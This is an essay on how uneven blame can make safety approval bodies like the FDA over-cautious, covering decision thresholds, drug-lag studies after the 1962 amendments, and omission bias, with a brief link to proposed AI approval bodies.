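# Asymmetric blame and excessive caution in independent safety approval bodies

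## Two kinds of error in a safety decision, and when caution becomes excessive

An approval body is an organisation whose permission a firm needs before it may sell a product or begin an activity. The best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. Such a body can err by approving a dangerous product or by keeping out a useful one. Economists, some doctors and some former officials have argued for decades that the FDA keeps out too many useful medicines, because Congress and the press punish its officials for a drug that kills but hardly notice a drug that never arrived. The argument took shape after Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, in response to the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide. It now bears on artificial intelligence too, because several authors have proposed an independent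 body to approve powerful models or to declare that a model has become dangerous. If the critics are right about the FDA, such a body might also be too cautious.

Whether they are right depends on what counts as too much caution. A body that rejects many good products may still be doing its job well if a single bad one would do enormous damage.

### Approval bodies and threshold bodies

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length on the FDA, describes approval as control over entry to a market. In his *Approval Regulation* (2009), the firm applies before it sells, submits an experimental record, and faces a regulator with a partial or full veto. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, adds that a firm may need explicit permission even to develop the product. The proposal is modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies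 types of aircraft. The FDA and the FAA both keep a product off the market until the firm convinces them that it is safe.

A threshold body has the narrower task of deciding whether a danger has reached the level at which restrictions agreed in advance will apply. AI developers have set themselves commitments of this form, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". In the report's example, a developer will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed such a threshold. Developers that act on that uncertainty are applying a rule-out standard, under which a threshold counts as crossed unless the evidence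 excludes it.

In these commitments the developer has usually judged its own model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of the AI company Anthropic under which the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision and then shared it with the board. An independent body would take that decision away from the firm and, as independence is usually understood, from politicians too. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Independence*, a reference page on utility regulation, defines independence as freedom to decide without interference from the government or individual ministers. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 mostly economic regulators in 26 countries, treats pressure from industry as an equal threat. It identifies the weak points as who nominates the head, who sets the budget, and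 where staff go to work afterwards. The FDA meets this standard only in part, since it is part of a government department.

This kind of independence stops other people from giving the officials orders, but not from blaming them afterwards. The OECD observes that agency heads come under more pressure than their staff because they are ultimately accountable for the decision.

### The two errors

An approval body can err by approving something whose harms exceed its benefits (a wrongful approval) or by refusing, delaying or restricting something whose benefits exceed its harms (a wrongful restriction). For a threshold body, the corresponding errors are missed alarms and false alarms.

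Most of the literature instead uses the statistical labels "Type I" and "Type II", but writers apply them in opposite ways. A Type I error is the rejection of a default hypothesis that is true, so the label depends on the default. If the default is that a new drug is not worth having, approving a bad drug is the Type I error. The political scientists Carpenter and Ting use the term this way in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), as does Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, in an article for the Hoover Institution. If the default is that the drug is fine, rejecting a good drug is the Type I error. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser use the term this way in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2014), as does the columnist Walter Williams in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018), which makes much the same complaint as Miller's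 article but with the labels reversed.

Wrongful restriction is also harder to count than wrongful approval, because it comes in several forms. Outright refusal is the easiest to trace, since it leaves an application and a decision on record. Delay is harder. A two-year delay to a drug that would save 100 lives a year loses 200 lives, but only if neither year of review taught the agency anything worth knowing. Products that nobody develops because approval would cost more than they are expected to earn are the hardest to trace, since they never reach the agency and leave no record there. Miller, writing around 2000, put the cost of bringing one drug to market at more than $500 million and the time at 12 to 15 years. These are a critic's figures, and firms would run some of the trials even if regulators didn't require them.

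Carpenter and Ting built a formal model of this last point. In it, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and chooses at each stage whether to submit, run another costly experiment or withdraw. Firms with good private information and good early results tend to submit soonest, and the others test further or give up. The regulator's reputation for strictness therefore affects which applications it receives. A low refusal rate might mean that the agency is lenient, or that it is so strict that firms apply only when they are nearly certain to succeed. Some products are rightly abandoned, and the agency's files don't record that benefit of strictness either.

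### The decision rule

Suppose a product is harmful with probability *p*. If it is harmful, approving it costs *H*; if it is good, approving it gains *B*. Refusing it yields zero either way. Approval is then worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which rearranges to *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Medical decision theory has the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), and notes that clinicians have not widely adopted the rule. The two versions agree, since the doctor's formula gives the lowest acceptable chance that treatment does good and the regulator's gives the highest acceptable chance that the product does harm.

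A drug that would save 100 lives if good and cause 400 deaths if bad has a cut-off of 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. At a 20% chance that the drug is bad, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 80 lives. The cut-off depends only on the loss ratio, which is how many times worse for society one wrongful approval is than one wrongful restriction. Here the ratio is 4, so the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4).

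Even a body that applies the 20% cut-off perfectly will approve some products that have nearly a one-in-five chance of being harmful, and some of those will kill people. An agency that never made a wrongful approval would almost certainly be refusing too much. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website run by critics of the agency, makes this point with rough figures, arguing that a faster FDA might cause hundreds of extra deaths and still leave the public better off if it saved thousands of lives. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the real figures are of that size.

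The same logic justifies some false alarms by a threshold body. If a missed alarm is four times as bad as a false one, the body should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 20%, and four in five alarms just above that line will be false. With a loss ratio of 99, the trigger point drops to 1%. A body over-triggers when it declares a threshold crossed more readily than the loss ratio warrants, so a record full of false alarms does not prove over-triggering. A rule-out standard also implies a loss ratio, even if nobody has written it down. If "ruled out" means a probability below 5%, the standard is right when a missed alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one.

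The rule as stated allows only approval or refusal, but a real body can also ask for more evidence. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the doctor's version of the problem, with further testing the right choice when the probability falls between them. If the drug in the example has a 10% probability of harm, approving it at once gains 50 lives on average (90 saved, 40 lost). A trial that settled the question would raise the average gain to 90, because the agency would refuse the drug if it proved harmful. The trial is therefore worth having as long as fewer than 40 lives are lost by waiting. If more are lost, the delay is a wrongful restriction, even if the agency eventually approves the drug.

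Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that using a treatment produces evidence about it. They compare two treatments over two periods. One is known to work half the time. The other has an unknown success rate, with every rate equally likely, so it also averages one half. A patient who starts with the unknown treatment switches if it fails and keeps it if it works, because a first success raises the chance of a second to two thirds. That patient can expect about 1.08 successes, against exactly 1 with the known treatment. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore see uncertainty about a drug as a reason to try it, and they think the FDA has this backwards. But the gain in the example comes entirely from switching after a failure, so it depends on the failure showing up quickly and on somebody still being able to withdraw the product.

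### A large harm or a frightened official

Now suppose that the official who decides feels the full harm of a wrongful approval but only a tenth of the benefit lost through a wrongful restriction. The 100 lives count as 10, and the cut-off falls to 10 / (10 + 400), about 2.4%. The official would therefore reject the drug with a 10% chance of harm, even though approving it would save a net 50 lives on average.

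The fault here is blame asymmetry: the gap between the blame an official expects for a wrongful approval and for a wrongful restriction, beyond what the loss ratio warrants. Unequal blame is not a fault in itself. An official who expected four times as much blame for the wrongful approval would choose the 20% cut-off and serve the public well. In the example the official expects forty times as much. (Why blame should fall so unevenly is a question with its own literature.)

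Excessive caution is hard to identify from outside, because an official who cared only about the public good could arrive at the same 2.4% by believing that a bad drug would kill 4,000 people.

| What the decider counts | Benefit if good | Harm if bad | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's losses as they are | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Harm by commission weighted 1.5 times | 100 | 600 | 14.3% |
| A tenth of the lost benefit | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
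| A harm ten times larger, no blame motive | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |

The 1.5 in the table comes from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who use it to represent people who think it worse to be killed by a drug than to die for want of one. Someone with that weight would accept a 10% chance of being killed by a drug only if it had at least a 15% chance of saving them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would weigh the two deaths equally and maximise the chance of staying alive. But if the public does hold the heavier weight, it arguably belongs in the loss ratio, and an official who applies it is following the public's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their formula and treat it as the patient's or decision-maker's own valuation of harm. Whose valuation is used matters a good deal when one person decides for millions. In the example, though, a weight of 1.5 moves the cut-off only to about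 14%, whoever's valuation it is.

Carpenter and Ting make the same allowance. In their model, the regulator requires higher quality than the firm does by a fixed margin, which they note may represent what a risk-averse citizen or legislature would demand for fear of a safety disaster.

Two mistakes can also make a body too strict, even if it has no fear of blame. The first is to judge uncertain risks by the top of the plausible range. An official who does this with a cut-off of 20% will refuse a drug when the best estimate of the danger is 10% but the range extends to 25%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite work on the US Environmental Protection Agency which found that multiplying several such cautious assumptions together produced risk figures beyond the 99th percentile of the true range. They concede that nobody has documented the habit well for the FDA's drug decisions. The second mistake is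 to set separate bars for safety and efficacy, which would block some drugs that save lives on balance. They suspect the FDA of doing this. They give the example of Zeckhauser's wife, whose doctors disliked offering a bone marrow transplant with a 4% death rate, although they guessed that it would raise her chance of surviving breast cancer by 10 percentage points. A 3% ceiling on treatment deaths would have ruled out the transplant.

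### What evidence would tell them apart

The clearest evidence would be the body's own estimates of *p*, *B* and *H*, written down before each decision. An outsider could then compute the cut-off and compare it with the one the body applied. This is not possible for the FDA. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that it is unclear what level of risk the agency finds too high or how it chooses that level. They also report that a 2012 amendment to the drug law called for a structured assessment of benefits and risks but did not settle how to balance them.

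Failing that, one can estimate the body's cut-off from the products that only just passed. Averages over all approvals don't help, because most approved products may have been easy cases. If about one in forty of the marginal products turns out to be harmful, the body has been using a cut-off near 2.4%. Calling that too strict still requires an estimate of the loss ratio from people who do not face the blame. Comparisons between countries can mislead because the products differ. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a finding that drugs approved first in other countries later showed more adverse reactions in the United States than drugs the FDA had approved first, and they suspect that the riskier drugs tend to go abroad first.

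We can't identify the motive from any of this. To do so, we would have to see whether decisions change when blame changes but the harm stays the same. Such cases are rare because events that bring blame usually bring information too. After a patient died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the FDA stopped that trial and the university's other gene-therapy studies, then halted similar work elsewhere, including two cancer experiments by the company Schering-Plough. Miller calls this reaction disproportionate, and it may have been, but a death that nobody can yet explain is also a reason to revise *p* upwards.

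Miller's account of the first human insulin made by gene-splicing is better evidence. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The two men disagreed only about how the decision would look, so this is about as close as testimony is likely to come to showing an official acting purely from fear of blame. But it is one story, from a man campaigning for reform, and the supervisor's boss signed the approval while the supervisor was on holiday.

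## 1962 to 1980: the thalidomide law and the first estimates of drug lag

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an American firm had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it did not need the agency's approval to sell it. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days (180 at the most), the firm could start selling. In 1960 the application for thalidomide, already popular in Europe, went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer. She thought the testing was inadequate and repeatedly told the firm that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day period each time. The drug was still under review when European doctors linked it to an epidemic of birth defects, and President Kennedy later gave Kelsey a medal for keeping it off the American market.

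Thalidomide still reached Americans because the old law let firms distribute unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets, and about 20,000 patients took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women. Ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

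Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 over a different complaint, that firms were using exaggerated claims to sell minor variants of old drugs at high prices. Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), doubts that Congress would have acted on that complaint without thalidomide. The amendments required firms to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They removed the deadline, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. They also gave the agency control over tests on human subjects and over advertising claims. Requiring proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new control over human testing was much more relevant to what had gone wrong in the United States.

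Drug applications grew much longer. Seidman quotes an official of the drug company Parke-Davis, whose submissions ran to 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages in 1958, 12,370 pages in 1962 and about 72,000 pages in 1968. The amendments can't explain all of the growth, since the jump to 12,370 pages came in the year Congress passed them.

### Britain and America compared

Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, but less than the United States did. A Committee on Safety of Drugs reviewed new medicines before sale from 1963, but firms did not have to prove efficacy until 1971. British regulators relied more than American ones on outside experts and on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the two countries and produced the first detailed evidence for a "drug lag", the delay between a medicine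 reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another.

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that, from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. The count alone couldn't establish whether the drugs were worth having, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. When he surveyed doctors in both countries, the British doctors thought the drugs important, while the Americans mostly hadn't heard of them. He weighed the benefits against the extra side effects Britain had suffered and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. He and the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna covered the comparison at book length in *Regulation and Drug Development*.

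Much of this rests on one pharmacologist's reading of the evidence, and doctors may well overrate the drugs they are used to prescribing. Wardell wanted new drugs released earlier, with closer monitoring and some control over how doctors used them, rather than a return to the old law.

The FDA at first denied there was a problem. At Senate hearings in 1973, the head of its Bureau of Drugs said he knew of no significant drug "known to be safe and effective" that was missing from the American market. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA itself decided which drugs were known to be safe and effective. The following year, a new head of the bureau withdrew the denial, and Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress never investigated a failure to approve a drug.

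Firms' behaviour supports Wardell. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), followed drugs discovered in American laboratories and sold in Britain. Of the 57 that reached Britain in 1960–62, 38 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of the 28 that reached Britain in 1972–74, only 8 had, and 12 were not on sale in the United States at all. Some of those 12 may have needed more time, so the last figure may exaggerate the change. Still, American firms were launching their own discoveries in Britain, a much smaller market, before launching them at home, even though they had to manufacture them abroad because American law barred the export of unapproved drugs.

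The lag lasted well beyond the 1970s. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. But 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a far narrower gap than Wardell's four to one. By then the countries differed much more in when patients got a drug than in whether they got it.

### Peltzman's estimate

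Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied whether the 1962 law had left consumers better off. He began with new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single compound that nobody has marketed before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year did from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, Peltzman assumed that firms want a larger stock of compounds when they expect a larger market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. Using data for the 15 years from 1948 to 1962, he obtained this equation:

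new drugs in a year = −2,990 + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × (drugs introduced so far)

Prescriptions and spending are three-year averages centred two years earlier, to allow for development time. The 0.67 means that firms closed about two thirds of the gap each year. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation, including the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. With figures for the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 lower on average, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

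A shortfall of 25 drugs a year would be welcome if all 25 were useless. To value them, Peltzman used consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. With a straight demand curve, this is the area of a triangle. He measured the price of new drugs relative to older drugs for similar conditions, and their sales as a share of prescriptions. For drugs introduced in 1960–62, he estimated that demand would have vanished at 1.872 times the price of the older drugs. Buyers actually paid 1.199 times that price, and the new drugs took about 12.6% of a market worth $1.22 billion a year at 1970 levels. The surplus was therefore:

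½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.126 × $1.22 billion ≈ $52 million a year

For drugs introduced after the law, the same calculation gives about $10 million. The loss of $42 million a year lasts as long as doctors would have kept prescribing the missing drugs. If it is permanent, its present value at a 10% discount rate is $420 million, and each further year under the law added another loss of that size.

This assumes that doctors' first opinion of a new drug is correct, which Kefauver had disputed. If advertising had misled them, demand for the older drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. Peltzman found that it barely changed. The drugs of 1960–62 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories a year after launch and again three years later, while their relative price fell from 1.41 to 1.33. Demand for the later drugs fell slightly less. Even when he attributed the whole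 difference to disappointed expectations, he found only $0.4 million of waste in the first year. After adjustments for waste and for changes in demand over time, the law's cost came to about $400 million for each year's missing drugs, or $330 million if drugs stay useful for only 15 years.

Peltzman then checked the doctors' judgment against three groups of experts. Hospitals, which often buy from lists drawn up by specialist committees, were slow to adopt the drugs of 1960–62, but within four years they were buying them almost as heavily as everybody else. Illinois and California kept lists of cheap, effective drugs for patients on public assistance. Drugs from before and after the law were about equally likely to be on the Illinois list. California's list included 43% of the older drugs and 29% of the newer ones.

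The third group gave some support to the law. The American Medical Association's Council on Drugs had published evaluations of 80 of the drugs from 1960–62, and Peltzman classed 16 of them as either unproven or no better than something cheaper. He classed only 9 of 94 later drugs this way, a fall from 20% to just under 10%. On pessimistic assumptions about how doctors used these drugs, he put the saving at $100–150 million a year, then cut it by more than half because sales of doubtful drugs tended to fall anyway. After adding a cost of $50 million a year for weaker price competition, he concluded that the law cost consumers the same as a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on prescription drugs.

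Peltzman warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude. The size of the triangle depends on how strongly price affects sales. He estimated this effect in two ways, got answers that differed by a factor of ten, and took the midpoint of the underlying coefficients. A different weighting of the data cut the estimated first-year loss by about a third. He also acknowledged that the method is unsuited to exceptionally harmful or exceptionally good drugs, so the tax figure leaves out the possibility of another thalidomide or another penicillin. He dealt with such drugs in a separate study, which Seidman describes as necessarily speculative.

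The main dispute was over whether doctors' prescribing shows what a drug is worth. Doctors choose the drug but don't pay for it or take it, and Seidman argues that they generally can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. If that is right, steady sales don't show that a drug works. Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman on this point at the 1973 hearings, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it at all. In Peltzman's favor, the 16 doubtful drugs lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year, so doctors were learning something. But four of the 16 gained share, and a few years is a long time for doctors to take to find out that a drug does nothing.

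Peltzman interpreted the fall in demand after 1962 as a loss of useful information, because the law restricted what firms could tell doctors and kept some products out altogether. But thalidomide had also given doctors good reason to be warier of any new drug. To the extent that their caution was sensible, the smaller triangle reflects a better judgment of what new drugs were worth, and part of the surplus he counted as lost was never real.

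Economists took up the method too. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's study in the same journal, borrowing his title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, returned to the approach nearly half a century later.

### How much of the fall was due to the law?

Peltzman's forecast accounts for demand for drugs but includes almost nothing about the difficulty of discovering them, so his estimate of 25 missing drugs a year also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made this criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) and listed the rival explanations. The easy discoveries of the 1950s might have used up the best research opportunities. Thalidomide might have frightened firms and doctors even if Congress had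 not acted. Better science had made safety testing more expensive, and firms would have done much of it anyway for fear of lawsuits. The FDA had also argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but Grabowski and his colleagues found little support for this in the lists of important drugs or in sales.

An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily used only American data to try to separate the effect of the law from that of the exhaustion of research opportunities, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the exhaustion effect almost vanished, which suggested that the measure of exhaustion was unreliable.

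They used Britain as a control. A dwindling supply of scientific opportunities, the shock of thalidomide and better safety tests should have affected both countries, while the American amendments mainly affected the United States. For each country, they divided the number of new drugs discovered by its own laboratories and put on sale there by research spending about five years earlier.

| Years of introduction | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
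|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. Grabowski and colleagues also fitted an equation to the American data, with the background decline fixed at the British rate of 15% a year, and estimated that the amendments raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of about 2.3. Other versions, including one that measured strictness by the FDA's average approval time (which rose from 7 months to 27), gave factors as low as about 1.8. On these figures, the law caused a little over a third of the total increase in cost. Their conclusion that it "at a minimum, doubled" the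 cost is slightly stronger than their lowest estimate supports.

Britain is an imperfect control. British firms also wanted to sell in America, and Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963, so regulation caused some of the British decline too. That makes the estimate too low. Two other features could make it too high. The British series has only two years before 1962, so an unusually good or bad pair of years would distort the comparison. The equation also treats all of 1962 as under the new law, although Congress passed the amendments only in October and the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959.

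Even so, this is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, and it attributes less of the decline in new drugs to the law. If the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug, the same research money would have produced about 32 new drugs a year in the 1960s without them, instead of the actual 16. That implies a loss of about 16 drugs a year, compared with Peltzman's estimate of 25. The calculation is rough, since firms might also have spent more on research under a lighter law. Neither estimate measures how many of the missing drugs would have been any good.

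The higher cost also changed who developed drugs. Grabowski and Vernon counted 51 firms that introduced at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61 and 23 in 1967–71. Between those periods, the four largest firms' share of all drug sales stayed about the same, at 26%, but their share of sales of new drugs doubled to 49%.

### The beta-blocker claim

Critics of the FDA usually cite a death toll rather than a percentage tax, and the best-known one concerns beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. In Williams's version, European doctors were widely using these drugs in the mid-1970s to prevent second heart attacks, while the FDA had stopped approving them because they caused cancer in animals. In 1981 the agency approved "the first such drug" and announced that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Williams concludes that as many as 100,000 people may have died waiting, which is 17,000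 a year for about six years. He places them in the "invisible graveyard", the critics' name for people who died because a useful product came late or never.

Other beta blockers were already available in the United States when the FDA approved timolol in 1981. Propranolol was on sale by the time of the 1973 hearings, as Seidman notes, and the FDA had approved metoprolol for high blood pressure in 1978. Timolol was the first that could be marketed for the long-term protection of heart attack survivors, but American doctors could legally have prescribed propranolol for that purpose years earlier, and it would have worked. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, a government-funded study of more than 3,800 American survivors, ended ahead of schedule in October 1981 because about a quarter fewer patients were dying on propranolol than on a placebo.

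In 1975 nobody could have been confident of that. The early trials of beta blockers after heart attacks were mostly small, and their results conflicted. A small Swedish trial of alprenolol in 1974 and a much larger international trial of practolol in 1975 were encouraging, though the benefit of practolol appeared mainly in patients with damage to the front wall of the heart. The first convincing result came in April 1981, when the Norwegian Multicenter Study Group reported 98 deaths among patients taking timolol and 152 among a similar number taking a placebo. The FDA approved timolol for this use later that year.

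The death toll therefore depends heavily on the date from which the delay is counted. If the delay is counted from the Norwegian trial, it was under nine months and led to fewer than 13,000 deaths, even supposing that every suitable patient would have begun treatment at once. Counting from 1975 makes the delay about six years and gives Williams's total. But the largest favourable trial by 1975 was of practolol, which doctors in Britain found, after some years of use, could damage the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. Some patients lost their sight and some died, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug from general use in the mid-1970s.

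This is awkward for the critics, because practolol was one of their main examples. When Senator Nelson demanded the name of a valuable drug that Americans lacked, Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, another British beta blocker. The case for them was reasonable at the time, because both had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs than propranolol and so suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take it. Oxprenolol did not share practolol's fate, and its absence probably did harm some of those patients. Slow approval may also have kept useful knowledge from spreading, since no American firm could advertise a beta blocker for heart-attack survivors before 1981. These losses are real, but nobody has shown that they approach 100,000 deaths.

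High blood pressure makes a better case against the FDA. According to *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), the agency approved no new drug for it between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. From 1968 to 1972 it approved no new cardiovascular drugs of any kind. FDA staff told Seidman that the trouble with heart drugs was partly due to one official who had the power to block them. He distrusted what drug companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. By his colleagues' account he was too cautious, but they described a man with firm opinions and did not mention fear of blame. The FDA's managers began to clear the bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that the agency had "improved markedly".

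## 1974 to 2015: explanations of why blame falls on one side

In September 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained at a congressional hearing that the FDA could not find one hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. He said hearings that criticised an approval had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them, and he thought the message "could not be clearer". Seidman takes these remarks from the U.S. Senate's published record, *Regulation of new drug R. & D.* (1975).

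Schmidt ran the agency, and his remark suggested a motive for the drug lag. But he did not explain why Congress behaved this way, or say whether other people who could make trouble for the agency did the same. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have since offered several explanations, some of which predict that officials will be too lenient.

### Schmidt's remark and the hearings that followed

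Schmidt was speaking from experience. By the time he took over the FDA in 1973, a group of its employees had complained to Congress about the agency. He went straight into hearings about the complaints, according to a biographical note from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists alleged that their superiors always supported them when they recommended a drug but commonly harassed them when they questioned one. Schmidt testified before the U.S. Senate that August.

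Even then, the remark needed some qualification. Senator Nelson's 1973 hearings had been about missing drugs, although he used them to attack the FDA's critics rather than the FDA. Seidman also mentions evidence that congressional interest helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. By the end of the decade the remark was out of date. Subcommittees of the House science committee held hearings on slow approvals in 1979 and 1981, and in 1980 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *FDA Drug Approval: A Lengthy Process That Delays the Availability of Important New Drugs*. Congress also kept investigating approvals. In 1983 a House committee reported on "deficiencies" in the FDA's handling of Oraflex, an arthritis drug that its maker had withdrawn after reports of deaths, and it later examined the approval of the antidepressant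 Merital.

Congress does now investigate failures to approve, at least when patients know which product they want. The drug-lag hearings of the 1970s relied on economists and pharmacologists. At a Senate committee hearing in 2016, the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, called on the FDA to approve a drug made by Sarepta (Brennan, 2016, *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues*). In July 2026 a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) criticised the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, although advocates and scientists thought such a trial unethical.

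Hearings show where Congress directs its attention, but not whether that attention is out of proportion to the harm. Ten years of hostile hearings also did not make every official timid. A government inquiry into the scientists' charges found in 1977 that the FDA's leaders had pushed aside, sometimes unlawfully, medical officers who took an "adversarial" view of drug companies. The leaders believed that the agency should approve drugs more readily, and they acted on that belief while Congress was attacking them for it. The inquiry did not find that industry controlled them. Fear of blame may have weighed more on the reviewers below them, who had less power to defend themselves.

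### Victims with names and victims in statistics

The most common explanation for the imbalance is that approving something harmful produces victims whom everybody can identify. When a drug injures people, Seidman observes, Congress can look at photographs, listen to grieving families and trace the harm to a particular decision. A patient who dies for lack of a drug appears to have died of the disease. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* illustrates this with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills him, reporters film him in his hospital bed and interview his parents, but if he dies when an unapproved drug would have saved him, his parents and doctors probably don't know that.

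Sympathy is part of the explanation. Seidman draws a comparison with mining, where society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on safety measures that would save more miners. Small and Loewenstein tested the effect in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They gave people money, took it back from some of them at random, and invited the others to share what they had kept. People gave more when the recipient had already been drawn at random from those who lost their money than when the draw was still to come, although they knew nothing about the recipient in either case. The experiment measured generosity, and blaming an official may work differently.

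Lack of information explains the rest of the asymmetry. People can't complain about deaths they have never heard of, even if they care equally about every victim. The critics' page adds that a wrongful approval tends to get corrected, because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, while a wrongful refusal can go unnoticed for years.

But victims of a bad drug are not always easy to recognise. Doctors could connect thalidomide with its victims because the deformities were unusual. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack harms people who might have had one anyway, so only a comparison of large groups will reveal the harm. Seidman accepts that a preference for identifiable victims can lead to too little protection when most victims are anonymous.

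### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Some psychologists think people would judge the two errors differently even if both sets of victims were equally visible. They call this omission bias, a tendency to treat harm caused by an action as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In the best-known experiments on it, Ritov and Baron (1990, *Reluctance to vaccinate*) asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. Participants then stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

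A parent who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. Among those who were reluctant, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk at all. An average limit of 5 means counting a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the flu. In the drug example used earlier, with 100 lives saved or 400 lost, a weight of 2 would lower the acceptable chance of harm from 20% to about 11%. An official who ignores nine tenths of the lost benefit would lower it much further, to 2.4%.

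Ritov and Baron then told people that the vaccine's deaths would all fall within a "risk group", for which no test was available. The overall chance of death stayed the same, yet people became more reluctant to vaccinate. Telling them that deaths from the flu would fall within a risk group made no difference. People seem to find a deadly action harder to accept when missing information could have prevented the death. Regulators often face this situation, because rare side effects tend to affect patients nobody can identify beforehand.

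*Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) is more relevant to blame because it reports how people judged somebody else's conduct. In one of its stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a salad dressing that the opponent is allergic to or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Of 33 people, 10 thought the recommendation was worse, none thought the silence was worse, and 23 made no distinction.

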